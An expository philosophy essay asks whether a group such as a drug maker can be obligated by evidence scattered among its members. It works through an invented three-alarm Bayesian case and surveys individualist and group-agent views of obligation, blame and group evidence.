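# Can a group be obligated by evidence that no single member holds?

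## The question and a case to test answers on

Moral philosophers who study collective obligation ask whether a group, such as a company, a court or a handful of strangers at an accident, can have a duty, and how that duty relates to the duties of its members. Members of a group often hold different pieces of the relevant information, so that only the combined pieces show what the group should do. Each member may then act sensibly on what they know while the group does wrong. Philosophers disagree over whether the group had an obligation to act on the combined evidence, whether it deserves blame for failing to, and whether either claim means more than that somebody should have spoken up or asked.

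### Three alarms

In an invented case, a drug maker sells a medicine in three regions and employs a safety officer in each. Before any results come in, the probability that the medicine harms the liver is 5%. Each officer runs a check on the patients in their own region. The check has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the medicine is harmful and a 20% chance if it is safe. Given whether the medicine is harmful, the results are independent, so a false alarm in one region doesn't make a false alarm in another more likely. Withdrawing a safe medicine and selling a harmful one are equally bad, so withdrawal is the better choice once the probability that the medicine is harmful passes 50%.

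Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm after each alarm. In its odds form, the rule multiplies the odds of harm before the alarm by how many times likelier the alarm is if the medicine is harmful than if it is safe. The odds of harm start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An alarm is four times as likely from a harmful medicine as from a safe one (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so each alarm multiplies the odds by four.

| Alarms known | Odds of harm | Probability of harm | Better choice |
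|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | Keep selling |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% | Keep selling |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% | Keep selling |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% | Withdraw |

All three offices see an alarm, but the officers don't tell each other. Knowing of only one alarm, each officer puts the probability of harm at 17% and leaves the medicine on sale, which is the right choice at that probability. Someone with all three reports would have put the probability at 77% and withdrawn the medicine.

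No officer here holds a report that is decisive by itself. Two of them comparing notes would reach only a 46% probability that the medicine is unsafe, and a quiet result from the third office would have lowered that to 17%, because a quiet result is four times as likely if the medicine is safe. A vote would not help either, because the officers, going by their own estimates, would vote three to nothing to keep selling. *Pooled evidence* means the evidence of all the members taken together, whether or not anyone has combined it. Here it goes against the officers' unanimous and reasonable opinion.

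That is awkward for theories on which a group's justified beliefs are simply those of most of its members, since they imply that the drug maker justifiedly believes its medicine is probably safe. An essay on group justification in The Philosophers' Magazine argues against such theories with a different example. Ninety-nine prison guards all have good reason to think that one of three inmates is planning an escape, but a third of them suspect the first inmate, a third the second and a third the third. For each inmate, most of the guards have good reason to think him innocent. Going by the majority therefore leads to the conclusion that someone is planning an escape and also that no one is. The essay's solution is to consider the grounds for the members' beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves, and the case of the three alarms requires the same.

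A deductive version of the case doesn't use probabilities. One member of a group knows that *p*, another knows that if *p* then *q*, and neither knows *q*. For example, one officer might know which factory made the current batch, while another knows that everything from that factory is contaminated. Together, these facts entail that the batch is contaminated, and logicians would say that the group has distributed knowledge of it. The officer who knows where the batch came from may have no reason to worry at all, whereas the officers with the alarms each had at least a weak one.

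### What the facts require and what the evidence requires

Whether the company did wrong by leaving the medicine on sale depends partly on the sense of "ought". *Fact-relative obligation* is what an agent ought to do given all the facts, including those it doesn't know. *Evidence-relative obligation* is what an agent ought to do given the evidence it has, however things turn out. The terms are Derek Parfit's, and *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense just when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. Parfit also defined a belief-relative sense, tied to what the agent actually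 believes. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, sets this sense aside, partly because it seems to let people escape a duty by not believing an inconvenient truth.

These two senses give three standards for the drug maker, because there is more than one body of evidence. After three alarms there is still a 23% chance that the medicine is safe, so the facts and the pooled evidence can also support different answers.

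| Standard | If the medicine is harmful | If the medicine is safe |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | Withdraw | Keep selling |
| Pooled evidence (77%) | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| One officer's evidence (17%) | Keep selling | Keep selling |

Much of the argument for tying obligation to evidence rests on a 1991 example of Frank Jackson's, which Kiesewetter quotes. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) reports the values Michael Zimmerman used in his version of the case: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial one, 0 for no treatment and −100 for death. Drug A is then worth 40, while B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100)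 = −25. Jill should plainly give A. Yet relative to all the facts, she ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure, so she knows for certain that A is the wrong drug by that standard.

A case that goes back to Donald Regan (1980) has the same structure, but a group makes the choice. In the version Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) give in *Ifs and Oughts*, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, the water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one drowns all ten. If the rescuers block neither, one miner drowns whichever shaft they are in. The rescuers' evidence favours neither shaft, so blocking one saves five on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither. But it also sounds right that if the miners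 are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and likewise for B. It seems to follow that they ought to block one or the other. Kolodny and MacFarlane resolve this puzzle by denying that modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer *q* from "if *p* then *q*" and *p*, is always valid. Andrić, in *The Case of the Miners*, agrees that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft but would sooner reject the two conditionals, on the reading that produces the puzzle.

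One reply in defence of the fact-relative view, from G. E. Moore, is that we can act on a well-supported guess about what is best in light of the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that the rescuers could not choose to block neither on this basis, since they know that it is not the best act in light of the facts. They distrust the reply even where a guess is possible. A driver at a blind country intersection may be almost sure that no car is coming, and so that speeding through is best in light of the facts, but still ought not to speed. A ranking of the outcomes leaves out how much worse a collision is than a delay. The drug maker's threshold also depends on the stakes. If selling a harmful medicine were five times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, withdrawal would be right when the probability of harm was above one in six, so a single alarm, which puts it at 17.4%, would be enough.

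Another reply is that Jill ought to give the cure, whichever drug it is, but would deserve blame for taking the gamble. Kiesewetter objects that this leaves her without guidance, because she does not know how to carry out the instruction "give the one that cures". He adds that rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. If Jill held the fact-relative view, she would believe that she ought not to give A, so she would have to be either irrational or reckless with her patient's life.

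This is a strong argument about the "ought" of someone deciding what to do, but it does not show that there is only one "ought". Zimmerman's version assumes that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, and Smith uses that premise against Zimmerman's own view. In her example, Harry is a doctor whose patient has a tremor. He can do nothing or pick one of two treatments, and he has no idea how probable the outcomes are. A reliable colleague has told him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. At worst, the patient would lose the use of a foot if he does nothing, and could lose the use of a hand if he gives either treatment. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would do nothing, although he believes it wrong by the standard of expected value. By Zimmerman's reasoning, that standard would then have to be replaced by one that needs less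 information, which could itself be replaced by another. Smith concludes that the argument cannot establish any single account of obligation. Parfit himself advised using all the senses of "ought" and keeping them distinct.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, formally distinguish an objective "ought" from a subjective one. The objective "ought" depends on how acts compare in the agent's actual situation, and the subjective "ought" depends on how they compare across every situation the agent cannot tell apart from it. They discuss a puzzle from John Horty in which an agent wins €10 for guessing a hidden coin correctly, nothing for guessing wrongly, and €10 for declining to bet. A correct bet is as good as declining, so the agent has no objective obligation to decline, but it has a subjective one. In the deductive version of the drug case, pooling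 what the officers know rules out the situations in which the batch is clean.

Smith's objection matters for groups because pooled evidence, like the facts, is a standard that no single officer can apply. If an obligation must be able to guide whoever has it, the officers are not obligated to withdraw the medicine when the three reports sit in three offices. If an obligation doesn't have to be able to guide, we lose one of the main reasons for basing obligations on evidence rather than on facts.

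People also use "ought" relative to bodies of evidence that fall between an agent's own evidence and the full facts. An auditor who had read all three reports might tell an officer that she ought to withdraw the medicine. His advice would draw on more than her own evidence, but he would not be claiming to know whether the medicine is harmful. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a similar adviser in the mine case. He does not know where the miners are, but he knows enough hydrology to see that leaving both shafts open would now risk all ten lives, whereas blocking A would guarantee that nine survive. "You ought to block A" is natural advice from him, and it is relative to neither the rescuers' evidence nor the full facts. Further cases of this kind would seem to need further senses of "ought", which Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

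### Blame

An agent is *blameworthy* for a wrong when blaming it would be justified, which normally requires that the agent knew, or should have known, that the act was wrong. Simion, Kelp and Pettigrove (2024), in *Group Evidence, Group Belief, and Group Responsibility Transmission*, argue that, other considerations aside, an agent that breaks a norm is blameless if and only if it permissibly lacks the belief that it is doing wrong, because it neither has evidence of the wrong nor should have had any. Ignorance that fails this test is culpable ignorance and does not excuse the agent. They apply this condition to groups as well as individuals. Brown, in *Group excuse from blameless ignorance*, also holds that groups can have an excuse, and gives the example of a government that pleads that it did not know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was.

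Suppose no office had seen an alarm and the medicine turned out to be harmful. Selling it would have been wrong relative to the facts, but nobody would deserve blame. Suppose instead that the officers had compared their three reports, seen the 77%, and gone on selling a medicine that happened to be safe. They would deserve blame, even though selling it was wrong only relative to the evidence.

Under the fact-relative sense of "ought", ignorance can excuse a wrong. But under the evidence-relative sense, if the company lacked the evidence, it had no obligation to withdraw the drug, so there is no wrong to excuse. A critic who says that the drug maker did wrong but has an excuse must therefore either mean wrong relative to the facts, or count the three reports as the company's evidence when judging its obligation but treat the company as ignorant when judging its blame.

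Blaming a group can also hurt its members. Blomberg and Petersson (2024) hold that a group can violate a collective obligation without each member violating an individual one. When people blame the group, its members notice and may feel guilty. If guilt feelings are a kind of punishment, as John Stuart Mill thought, a member may suffer punishment for a violation she did not commit.

### Evidence within reach, and groups that can reach for it

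Each officer has one report and could get the other two by phone. Kiesewetter takes the evidence available to a person to be the facts she would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly. This covers more than what she has in mind at the moment, but it does not obviously include a colleague's files. He also warns against extending availability much further. Judith Jarvis Thomson, long a defender of the fact-relative view, came to hold roughly that what we ought to do depends on facts that are or could be available to some human being. Suppose Jill accepted this and knew that somebody she could not reach had found out which of B and C was the cure. She would again believe that she ought not to give A. Unlike Jill and that person, the officers can reach each other.

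The numbers in the case determine how much an officer stands to gain by asking her colleagues. If she has one alarm, she should put the chance that both colleagues have one too at 14% (0.17 × 0.64 for a harmful medicine, plus 0.83 × 0.04 for a safe one). Counting either mistake as a loss of 1, keeping the medicine on sale without asking has an expected loss of 0.17. Asking both colleagues first, and withdrawing the medicine only if all three have alarms, reduces the expected loss to about 0.10. So the same evidence that supports leaving the medicine on sale also supports calling them, provided calls take little time or effort. The officer in the deductive version, who knows only which factory made the batch, has no such figure to give her a reason to call.

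Simion and colleagues also recognise evidence that a group should have had. On their account, a group's social role comes with norms that require it to look into certain matters, and facts it would have learned by doing so can count against it. A drug maker's role plausibly includes finding out about side effects.

What a group can be expected to find out depends on what kind of group it is. A *group agent*, such as a company or a court, is organised well enough to form views and make decisions of its own. An *unorganised group* is several people with no shared procedure for deciding. *How We Fail to Know* (Schwenkenbecher 2021) covers groups ranging from corporations to "random collections" of bystanders who could in principle do something together. *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* (Blomberg and Petersson 2020) takes up a much-discussed example of Virginia Held's, in which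 unrelated passengers in a subway car witness an assault that none of them could usefully interrupt alone. Information can be scattered there too, if one passenger has seen that the attacker is unarmed and another has seen where the alarm handle is. The drug maker can adopt a rule that every office files its alarms centrally, whereas the passengers have no rule for sharing what they know and little time to make one.

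### Four positions

Philosophers' answers to whether such groups had an obligation fall into four positions.

- Only the members have duties, to share what others may need and to ask for what others may have, and a group's obligation consists in nothing more than its members' duties, a claim (*reduction*) close to the one that *Collective Obligations and the Moral Hi-Lo Game* defends for groups in general.
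- An organised group such as the drug maker has evidence of its own, distinct from what any one employee has, and its obligations and excuses depend on that evidence.
- Unorganised people can be obligated together as well, provided, as Blomberg and Petersson argue, that each of them is able to see the situation from the group's point of view and to think about what "we" ought to do.
- The facts, or else the information of whoever is making the judgement, settle what a group ought to do, whatever its members had to go on.

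## The view that only the members have duties, to share and to ask

Individualists about group obligation hold that the drug maker had no obligations beyond those of the people who work there. On their view, saying that the company should have withdrawn its medicine means that some officer should have reported an alarm, asked about the other alarms or set up a system for reporting them, and that somebody should then have taken the medicine off the market.

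An officer who knew of only one alarm was right to leave the medicine on sale, so the reduction cannot simply give each officer the company's obligation to withdraw it. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, makes a similar point about a removal company whose four members drop a piano on a child. The company ought to lift the piano, but no single member ought to, since none is strong enough. Each ought to take a share of the weight that suits his strength if he believes the others will take theirs, and to try to persuade or organise them if they hang back. Lawford-Smith accepts that the company has an obligation and explains how it passes to the members. An individualist can accept her account of what the members should do but deny that the company has an obligation. When the evidence is scattered, each member's share is to report what he knows, and persuading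 or organising the others includes phoning them and pressing for a rule that all alarms go to head office.

### When a member has to speak up or enquire

People know too much to share all of it, so individualists need to say when a member has a duty to share or to ask. One such duty arises when a member has a sign that her information may matter to someone else. In the deductive version of the drug case, the officer who knows about the contaminated factory can see that this matters to anyone who handles its products, whereas her colleague has no such sign. An individualist would attribute the company's mistake to the first officer's silence.

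Whether a person has a duty also depends on how much it would demand of her and on her abilities. A duty to send an email needs less justification than a duty to spend a month on research. Miller (2021), in *With Group Power Comes Great (Individual) Responsibility*, gives the example of a dermatologist who notices a deadly skin lesion on a fellow subway passenger. She may have a duty to warn him even if an untrained passenger with the same suspicion would not.

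A person's role can create duties by entitling others to rely on her. Goldberg (2017) argues in *Should have known* that a person should have known some facts even though her own evidence did not put her in a position to know them. On this account, she should have known a fact if she doesn't know it and someone else has, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what she knows that she could meet only by knowing it. Some legitimate expectations come from the roles people have in a social practice, and others from general moral and epistemic standards. An expectation is not legitimate just because people usually meet it. For example, most soccer players run fast, but the rules of soccer do not entitle anyone to expect it of them. Doctors who prescribe the medicine, however, may be entitled to expect a safety officer to keep up with what her company's other offices have found, whether or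 not the law also requires it. The doctors need not have heard of the alarms, because it is enough that they expect her to do her job responsibly and that she would have learned of the alarms by doing so.

Goldberg distinguishes "should have known" from culpable ignorance, so an officer who should have known might still not deserve blame. He also denies that "ought implies can" applies to "should have known", because it depends on what others may rightly expect of the officer. Lawford-Smith, by contrast, thinks that someone who has no way of knowing that a child is drowning in his swimming pool has no obligation to rescue the child. An individualist who wants members' duties to be able to guide them will have to side with Lawford-Smith, and can then use Goldberg's expectations only where the officer had some way of finding out.

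### What asking is worth

A duty to ask depends on whether the answers could change what the officer should do. If either mistake counts as a loss of 1, an officer with an alarm cuts her expected loss from 0.174 to 0.096 by asking both colleagues. The remaining loss is the chance that the medicine is harmful although at least one of them has no alarm (0.174 × 0.36 = 0.063), plus the chance that it is safe although both have one (0.826 × 0.04 = 0.033). Asking is worthwhile if it causes a loss of less than 0.078. If a wrong decision were as bad as losing 1,000 working days, she should be willing to spend up to 78 days asking.

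For an officer without an alarm, the probability of harm is only 1.3%, and learning of two alarms elsewhere would raise it to just 17%. She would keep the medicine on sale whatever her colleagues told her, so she would gain nothing by asking.

| What the officer knows | Highest probability of harm after further answers | What asking is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Her own alarm | 77% | 0.078 |
| Her own alarm and a colleague's alarm | 77% | 0.257 |
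| Her own alarm and a colleague's quiet result | 17% | 0 |
| Her own quiet result | 17% | 0 |

An officer with an alarm can also stop after one call if the first colleague has a quiet result, which happens about 70% of the time.

The officer without an alarm still has a duty to answer if a colleague calls to ask about her result. The question suggests that her result may matter, and answering takes almost no effort. Her quiet result will not lead to a withdrawal, but the caller needs it to rule out another alarm and stop looking.

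Volunteering information is less effective in this case than asking for it. An officer who rings both colleagues can bring all three alarms together by herself. If she only sends out her own report, each colleague reaches 46%, which is still too low for withdrawal. Her message makes it more than three times as valuable for either of them to ring the other, but if she expects them to file it and do nothing, she will see no point in sending it.

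Whoever designs the company's procedures can do a similar calculation before any results come in. If the offices never combine their reports, the medicine stays on sale whatever they find, and the expected loss is 0.05. If every office files its result centrally and the company withdraws the medicine after three alarms, the expected loss is 0.032. Central filing is therefore worth up to 0.018 per medicine. The gain is small because three alarms occur for only about one medicine in thirty, but over a hundred medicines it would prevent 1.8 mistakes on average. So a manager may have a duty to set up reporting even when no particular medicine is in doubt.

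### Higher standards for people in groups

A *responsibility deficit* is a wrong done by a group for which no member seems to be to blame. Miller argues that in most such cases particular members are to blame. We overlook them because we expect only the care that would be enough from someone acting alone, but people acting in a group have to take more. A driver who buys one replacement part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously, but a manufacturer who buys a million of them can't, because the chance that at least one will fail is about 63% if the failures are independent. Groups also divide up decisions, so each person sees less of what their contribution will lead to and has to try harder to find out. The value of asking rises in proportion to the harm a mistake would do, which supports the claim that members have to try harder.

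In one of Miller's cases, a car maker is considering a cheaper ignition switch. One of three engineers insists it is unsafe, another thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote and submit a single report, which the senior engineer writes. The design executive relies on this report when she tells the board that the switch is safe, and the board, which has to defer to her, approves it. Other employees have doubts too, but these never reach the board. Six drivers die before the company recalls the cars.

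Miller blames the senior engineer for not rechecking his conclusion when others had considerable doubts, and the other engineers for not pressing their doubts outside the official channels. Members with the knowledge and authority to shape a group's procedures also have what Miller calls caretaker responsibility. It resembles a parent's responsibility for a child's conduct, because groups cannot take enough moral care by themselves. In this case it falls on those who let a majority of three engineers settle a safety question, with no dissenting opinions and no appeal, and probably on those who knowingly kept that system going. An engineer who had fought the switch at every stage and been demoted for it would be blameless, as would a mailroom employee who knew nothing about the decision.

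The example suits Miller's view well, because people in the company had doubts that they could have passed on. The three drug officers had less evidence to act on, but each could have worked out that two phone calls were worth making, and whoever divided the safety work among three offices could have foreseen that someone would need to combine the results. Miller claims to account only for most deficits, and allows that a plane crash with a preventable but unheard-of combination of causes may be excusable the first time. The view therefore allows for cases in which every member did their duty.

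### Whether a member always fails when the group does

Collins, in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, accepts that group agents have duties, but argues that whenever a group agent fails in a duty, some member has failed in a duty too. On her account, when a group ought to do something, its members have *membership duties* to use their roles to bring it about. These duties can go beyond a member's job description. If a university ought to divest from fossil fuels, a lecturer has some duty to push for divestment even if her contract has nothing to do with the university's investments, though other duties may outweigh it. Members have to press for a division of roles that would probably be enough for the group to succeed, and then play their own parts in it. In the drug company, that would mean getting a reporting system adopted and then using it.

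Collins describes three ways to fail in these duties. A member may be negligent or malicious. The group's founders or managers may have failed to guard against such members, for example with backups and checks. Or a member may reasonably but wrongly believe that doing her part would be pointless, because the others won't do theirs or because someone else will see to everything. Collins considers this last failure blameless. She compares the member to someone who fails in his duty to save a drowning toddler but has an excuse, because he reasonably but wrongly believes he would drown in the attempt.

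Lawford-Smith disagrees, because she makes the duty depend on what the member reasonably believes. Suppose an officer doesn't send out her alarm because she reasonably but wrongly believes that her colleagues will ignore it. Collins would say that the officer failed in her duty but isn't to blame, while Lawford-Smith would say that she didn't fail in it. They disagree partly about the sense of "ought", since Collins's membership duties are fact-relative on this point and Lawford-Smith's are closer to evidence-relative. Lawford-Smith's view of duty also explains why she can hold that a group sometimes deserves blame for failing in its obligation when none of its members does.

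To defend her claim, Collins considers a group of three that votes separately on whether humans lack sentience, whether they are nutritious and whether they are a sustainable food source. Each proposition gets two votes, so the group concludes that it may kill and eat humans, although no member accepts all three propositions. Collins asks why two members voted that humans lack sentience. If they voted against their own beliefs, or hadn't thought properly about the question, they failed in a membership duty. If they had thought about it as well as they could and still got it wrong, Collins says that the group could not have avoided the mistake either and so, because "ought" implies "can", had no duty to avoid it. If an earlier decision of the group had limited what these members could think or find out, she would ask the same questions about that decision.

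Collins presents this as a reason to believe her claim, not as a proof. The step from the members' error to the group's inability is doubtful. She compares a group whose members reason carefully but wrongly to a person whose lungs cannot sustain a 100-kilometre run. But careful people who reach a false conclusion could sometimes have reached the true one. In the drowning case, a reasonable mistake also leaves the duty in place and provides only an excuse. Collins would need to explain why members' reasonable mistakes cancel the group's duty instead of just excusing the group.

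This problem does not arise in the case of the three alarms. The officers did not know each other's results, but they had telephones, so the company could have combined the reports. So if the company had a duty to withdraw the medicine, Collins's argument implies that someone should have asked, reported or arranged for reporting. Without "ought implies can", it would be harder to rule out a failure by the group alone. Goldberg mentions in a footnote that if no sanitation worker saw that some bins needed emptying, it is tempting to say that the Sanitation Department itself should have known, but he does not pursue the question.

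### Whether blaming the group lets individuals escape

Some of the appeal of individualism is practical, because blaming a group can protect the people in it. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska 2023) discusses two examples from Jennifer Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups*. In the first, National Semiconductor failed to test chips that it sold to the US Defense Department. The company took complete responsibility for defrauding the government and denied that any employee deserved blame. Hyska compares a group used in this way to a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps electricity away from whatever is inside. The second example shows that blaming individuals can also protect a company. Volkswagen blamed "a couple of software engineers" for the deception that let it evade emissions standards for years.

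Hyska also imagines an executive at a drug company who keeps a spokesperson ignorant of a product's dangers, so that when she calls it safe, nobody can say the company intended to deceive the public. Hyska presents this as a problem for Lackey's account of when a group lies. An individualist can handle the case more easily, because the executive deliberately kept the information from the spokesperson, and we can blame him or her for that without first settling what the company believed or intended.

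Miller also argues more generally that a company feels guilt or pressure only through its members, so blaming it does little good unless the blame reaches them. Blame that falls on every member is unfair to the engineer who fought the switch, unless it is so mild that it gives nobody much reason to reform the company. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants for the sake of argument that corporations can bear moral responsibility, but argues that we should not attribute it to them, because doing so achieves nothing desirable that we could not achieve without it. Both arguments are compatible with holding companies legally liable. Miller supports making companies pay for the harm their employees cause, just as parents may have to pay for damage their children cause even when the parents are not at fault.

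Philip Pettit, a leading defender of corporate responsibility, worries about the opposite danger, that if we never hold companies responsible, there will be wrongs for which nobody answers. How often each danger occurs is an empirical question that a few corporate scandals cannot settle. Even an answer would not show whether companies have obligations, since a company could have one even if blaming it did no good. Miller suggests that the consequences of holding someone responsible may help to determine who is responsible, but admits that this is less widely accepted than the rest of the account. Even if it is correct, it would apply primarily to blame, whereas the reduction is a claim about obligation.

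### What explains the duty to share

A group's obligation may be something more than its members' duties, even if a member is at fault whenever the group is. Collins rejects the reduction partly because she thinks the group's duty explains the members' duties. An officer asked why she should send in her alarm might well answer that the company ought to withdraw medicines that are probably harmful, and that it can't do this unless its officers report what they find. If the company's obligation were only a collection of duties like hers, it could hardly explain why she has one. The company's obligation to its patients also stays the same when officers leave and offices merge, even though different people then have to make different reports.

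Collins adds that a group can do things its members cannot do separately. A lifeguard team with an agreed division of roles can ensure that if Sandra doesn't drag the boat to the water, Sandy will. Without agreed roles, the same people would almost certainly fail at a complicated rescue, because none of them would know which part to play. So the team can have a duty to organise the rescue, and this duty does not break down into duties to fetch or steer the boat.

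Individualists can reply that the harm at stake explains the officer's duty. If nobody puts the alarms together, patients may suffer liver damage, and she can help to prevent it by making two phone calls. Lawford-Smith explains the duties of strangers in this way. Suppose the removal men run off and four passers-by find the child under the piano. They may well have to organise themselves, and the reason can only be that it would be good if someone lifted the piano, because a group that doesn't exist yet can't be obliged to lift it. Lawford-Smith does not extend this explanation to organised groups, but an individualist can. It also accounts for duties that outlast the people who have them. A hospital ward needs watching whichever nurse is on shift, and each nurse takes on the duty when her shift begins.

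The two explanations can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the officer knows that nobody at head office reads the safety reports, so sending hers would do the patients no good. If her duties come from the harm at stake, she has no duty to send it and should perhaps go to a regulator instead. If they come from the company's obligation, it is easier to say that she should still send it, as her part in what the company ought to do. Individualists can accept that she has no duty to send the report, and blame the people at head office who don't read the reports.

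Individualists have more trouble explaining why she must look for side effects of her own company's medicine and not a rival's, even though the rival's may harm just as many people. They can say that she took on this job, and that doctors and patients rely on her to do it. But the job exists because the company needs to know whether its medicines are safe, and Collins could answer that this explanation still relies on the company's obligation. To avoid that, they have to say that the founders and managers themselves owed it to patients to create the job.

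## The view that an organised group has evidence of its own

If a company has obligations of its own, and obligations depend on evidence, then the company must have evidence of its own. The simplest proposal is that a company has whatever evidence its employees have. *Group Belief for a Reason* (Brown 2022) discusses a version from Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit, who suggest that a group may receive evidence through its members much as a person receives it through the senses. On this view, the drug maker would have had all three alarms as soon as its officers did, and its evidence would have supported withdrawing the medicine.

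Brown doubts that a group gets its members' evidence so easily. An employee may keep a fact to herself or know things that have nothing to do with the company. Many philosophers also think that a fact can be one of an agent's reasons only if the agent believes or knows it, and a group doesn't believe something just because one member does. If the beliefs of a fifth of the members were enough, a group would hold contradictory beliefs whenever another fifth believed the opposite.

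But counting only evidence that most members have would be worse. Only one of the three officers knows about each alarm, so none of the alarms would count. The company would be back at the 5% from before the checks, even though each officer has reached 17%. An account of group evidence therefore has to count some facts that only one employee knows, but not everything that any employee knows.

### What employees know in their roles

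One way to draw this line is by the employee's job. Kallestrup (2025), in *Knowledge-Qua in Groups*, starts from the view that a group knows something if a significant number of its *operative members* know it. Operative members are those with authority to make decisions for the group. Their number can be small, so a university may know that it faces a deficit even if only its senior managers have seen the figures.

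The obvious objection is that decision-makers know many things that their group doesn't. Suppose the same people run a tennis club and a library committee, and all of them know that the library is short of logic textbooks. The committee knows this, but it sounds odd to say that the tennis club does. For groups whose members fill connected roles, Kallestrup responds by counting only what members know by virtue of their roles in that group.

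On this view, the drug maker plausibly knew about each alarm. Each officer found hers by doing the job the company gave her, and she had the authority to decide whether the medicine stayed on sale in her region. If she had heard from a neighbour that a patient was ill, the case that the company knew would be weaker. Kallestrup argues only that members' knowledge can be enough for a group's knowledge. He is convinced by many of the arguments that some structured groups know more than their members, and does not try to answer them.

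The company can know about each of three alarms without knowing that the medicine is probably harmful. It might have all the evidence for that conclusion but not have drawn it, just as a person might read three letters without realising what they together imply. An evidence-relative obligation to withdraw the medicine requires only that the company have the evidence.

### Facts that a group knows or could know

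On Brown's account in *Groups as Epistemic and Moral Agents* (2024), as Simion and colleagues describe it, a group's evidence consists of the facts to which the group stands in an epistemically respectable relation, such as knowledge or justified belief. Brown leaves open which relation this is. She is also a functionalist about group belief, which means that a group believes something if it is in a state that plays the role of a belief, whatever that state consists of.

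Whether the alarms were the drug maker's evidence then depends on how they influenced its decisions. Each alarm guided a decision about sales in one region. If that is enough, the company believed in all three alarms, and its evidence supported withdrawal. But if a company's belief has to be able to guide the company as a whole, an alarm that had no influence on sales in the other two regions doesn't qualify. The definition allows either reading.

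Simion and colleagues drop the requirement that the group already know the facts. They count a fact as a group's evidence for a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable and the group is in a position to know it. A group is in a position to know a fact if it belongs to a type of group that can take up such facts and revise its beliefs in response. Drug makers as a type can collect and compare safety reports, so even a drug maker that neglected to do so may have had the evidence. But the company also belongs to a narrower type, drug makers whose offices never exchange results, and groups of that type lack this capacity, so Simion and colleagues would need a reason to prefer the broader type.

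They also use "in a position to know" broadly. Brown points out that philosophers usually reserve the phrase for what someone could learn from the evidence she already has, excluding what she could find out by asking other people. In that usual sense, the three alarms must already have been part of the drug maker's evidence for it to have been in a position to know that its medicine was probably harmful.

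Simion and colleagues can also appeal to the evidence that the drug maker's role required it to collect. Such evidence can remove a group's justification for a belief, so the company could not justifiably keep treating the medicine as safe.

They think Brown's account has trouble here. She holds that a group's ignorance is blameless when we could not reasonably have expected the group to know, given its duties to avoid wrongdoing. These duties depend partly on the group's cognitive capacity, so a laboratory with flawed safety checks might be excused because its checks are flawed. But Brown says the duties also depend on the stakes, the group's official role, legislation and industry standards. She could reply that these oblige a drug maker to build the capacity it lacks.

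A group that has evidence can have different obligations from a group that only should have obtained it. If the company had the three alarms, its evidence required it to withdraw the medicine. If it only should have had them, its evidence may have required it to collect the reports first, and to withdraw the medicine once it saw what they contained.

### Justified belief and full disclosure

Lackey approaches the question through belief, and holds that a company's beliefs should depend on what people in it really believe. One of her reasons concerns corporate lies, as Dunn explains in *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of her book of the same title. Some philosophers hold that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept. If so, the board of Philip Morris could agree to accept that smoking is safe, and the company would not be lying when it said so. A drug maker could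 likewise pass a resolution and so stop believing that its medicine is harmful.

Dunn finds this argument convincing against joint acceptance, but not against every view on which a group can believe something no member believes. A company's charter might set a rule for combining its members' judgements, with their actual beliefs as the inputs. The company could then have a belief that no member holds and that the members could not change at will.

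Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible*, quotes Lackey's account of when a group's belief is justified. It has two conditions.

- A significant percentage of the operative members justifiedly believe the proposition, and their grounds are coherent when added together.
- If the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and deliberated about it rationally, meeting their epistemic duties as individuals and as members, no evidence would emerge that left the proposition insufficiently probable.

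The demand for coherent grounds covers cases like the prison guards who all expect an escape but suspect different inmates. The mention of epistemic duties covers members who stop looking too soon. In Silva's version of one of Lackey's cases, three detectives spend ten minutes on a missing painting and conclude that someone has stolen it. Five more minutes would have shown that the curator had moved it for an exhibition. Their evidence supports their belief, but the belief is unjustified because they should have had more evidence.

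Applied to the three alarms, the two conditions give this result.

| Proposition | Do the officers justifiedly believe it? | Probability after full disclosure | Does the company justifiedly believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine is probably safe | Yes, all three | 23% | No |
| The medicine is probably harmful | No, none | 77% | No |

So the company was not justified in believing that its medicine was probably safe, although all its officers were. It also had no justified belief that the medicine was probably harmful. If companies ought to act on their justified beliefs, then on Lackey's account the company had no grounds for selling the medicine and none for withdrawing it. But evidence-relative obligation depends on what the evidence supports, whether or not anyone believes it. Someone who thinks the company ought to have withdrawn the medicine could therefore keep the full-disclosure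 test as a measure of the company's evidence and drop the requirement that members share the belief.

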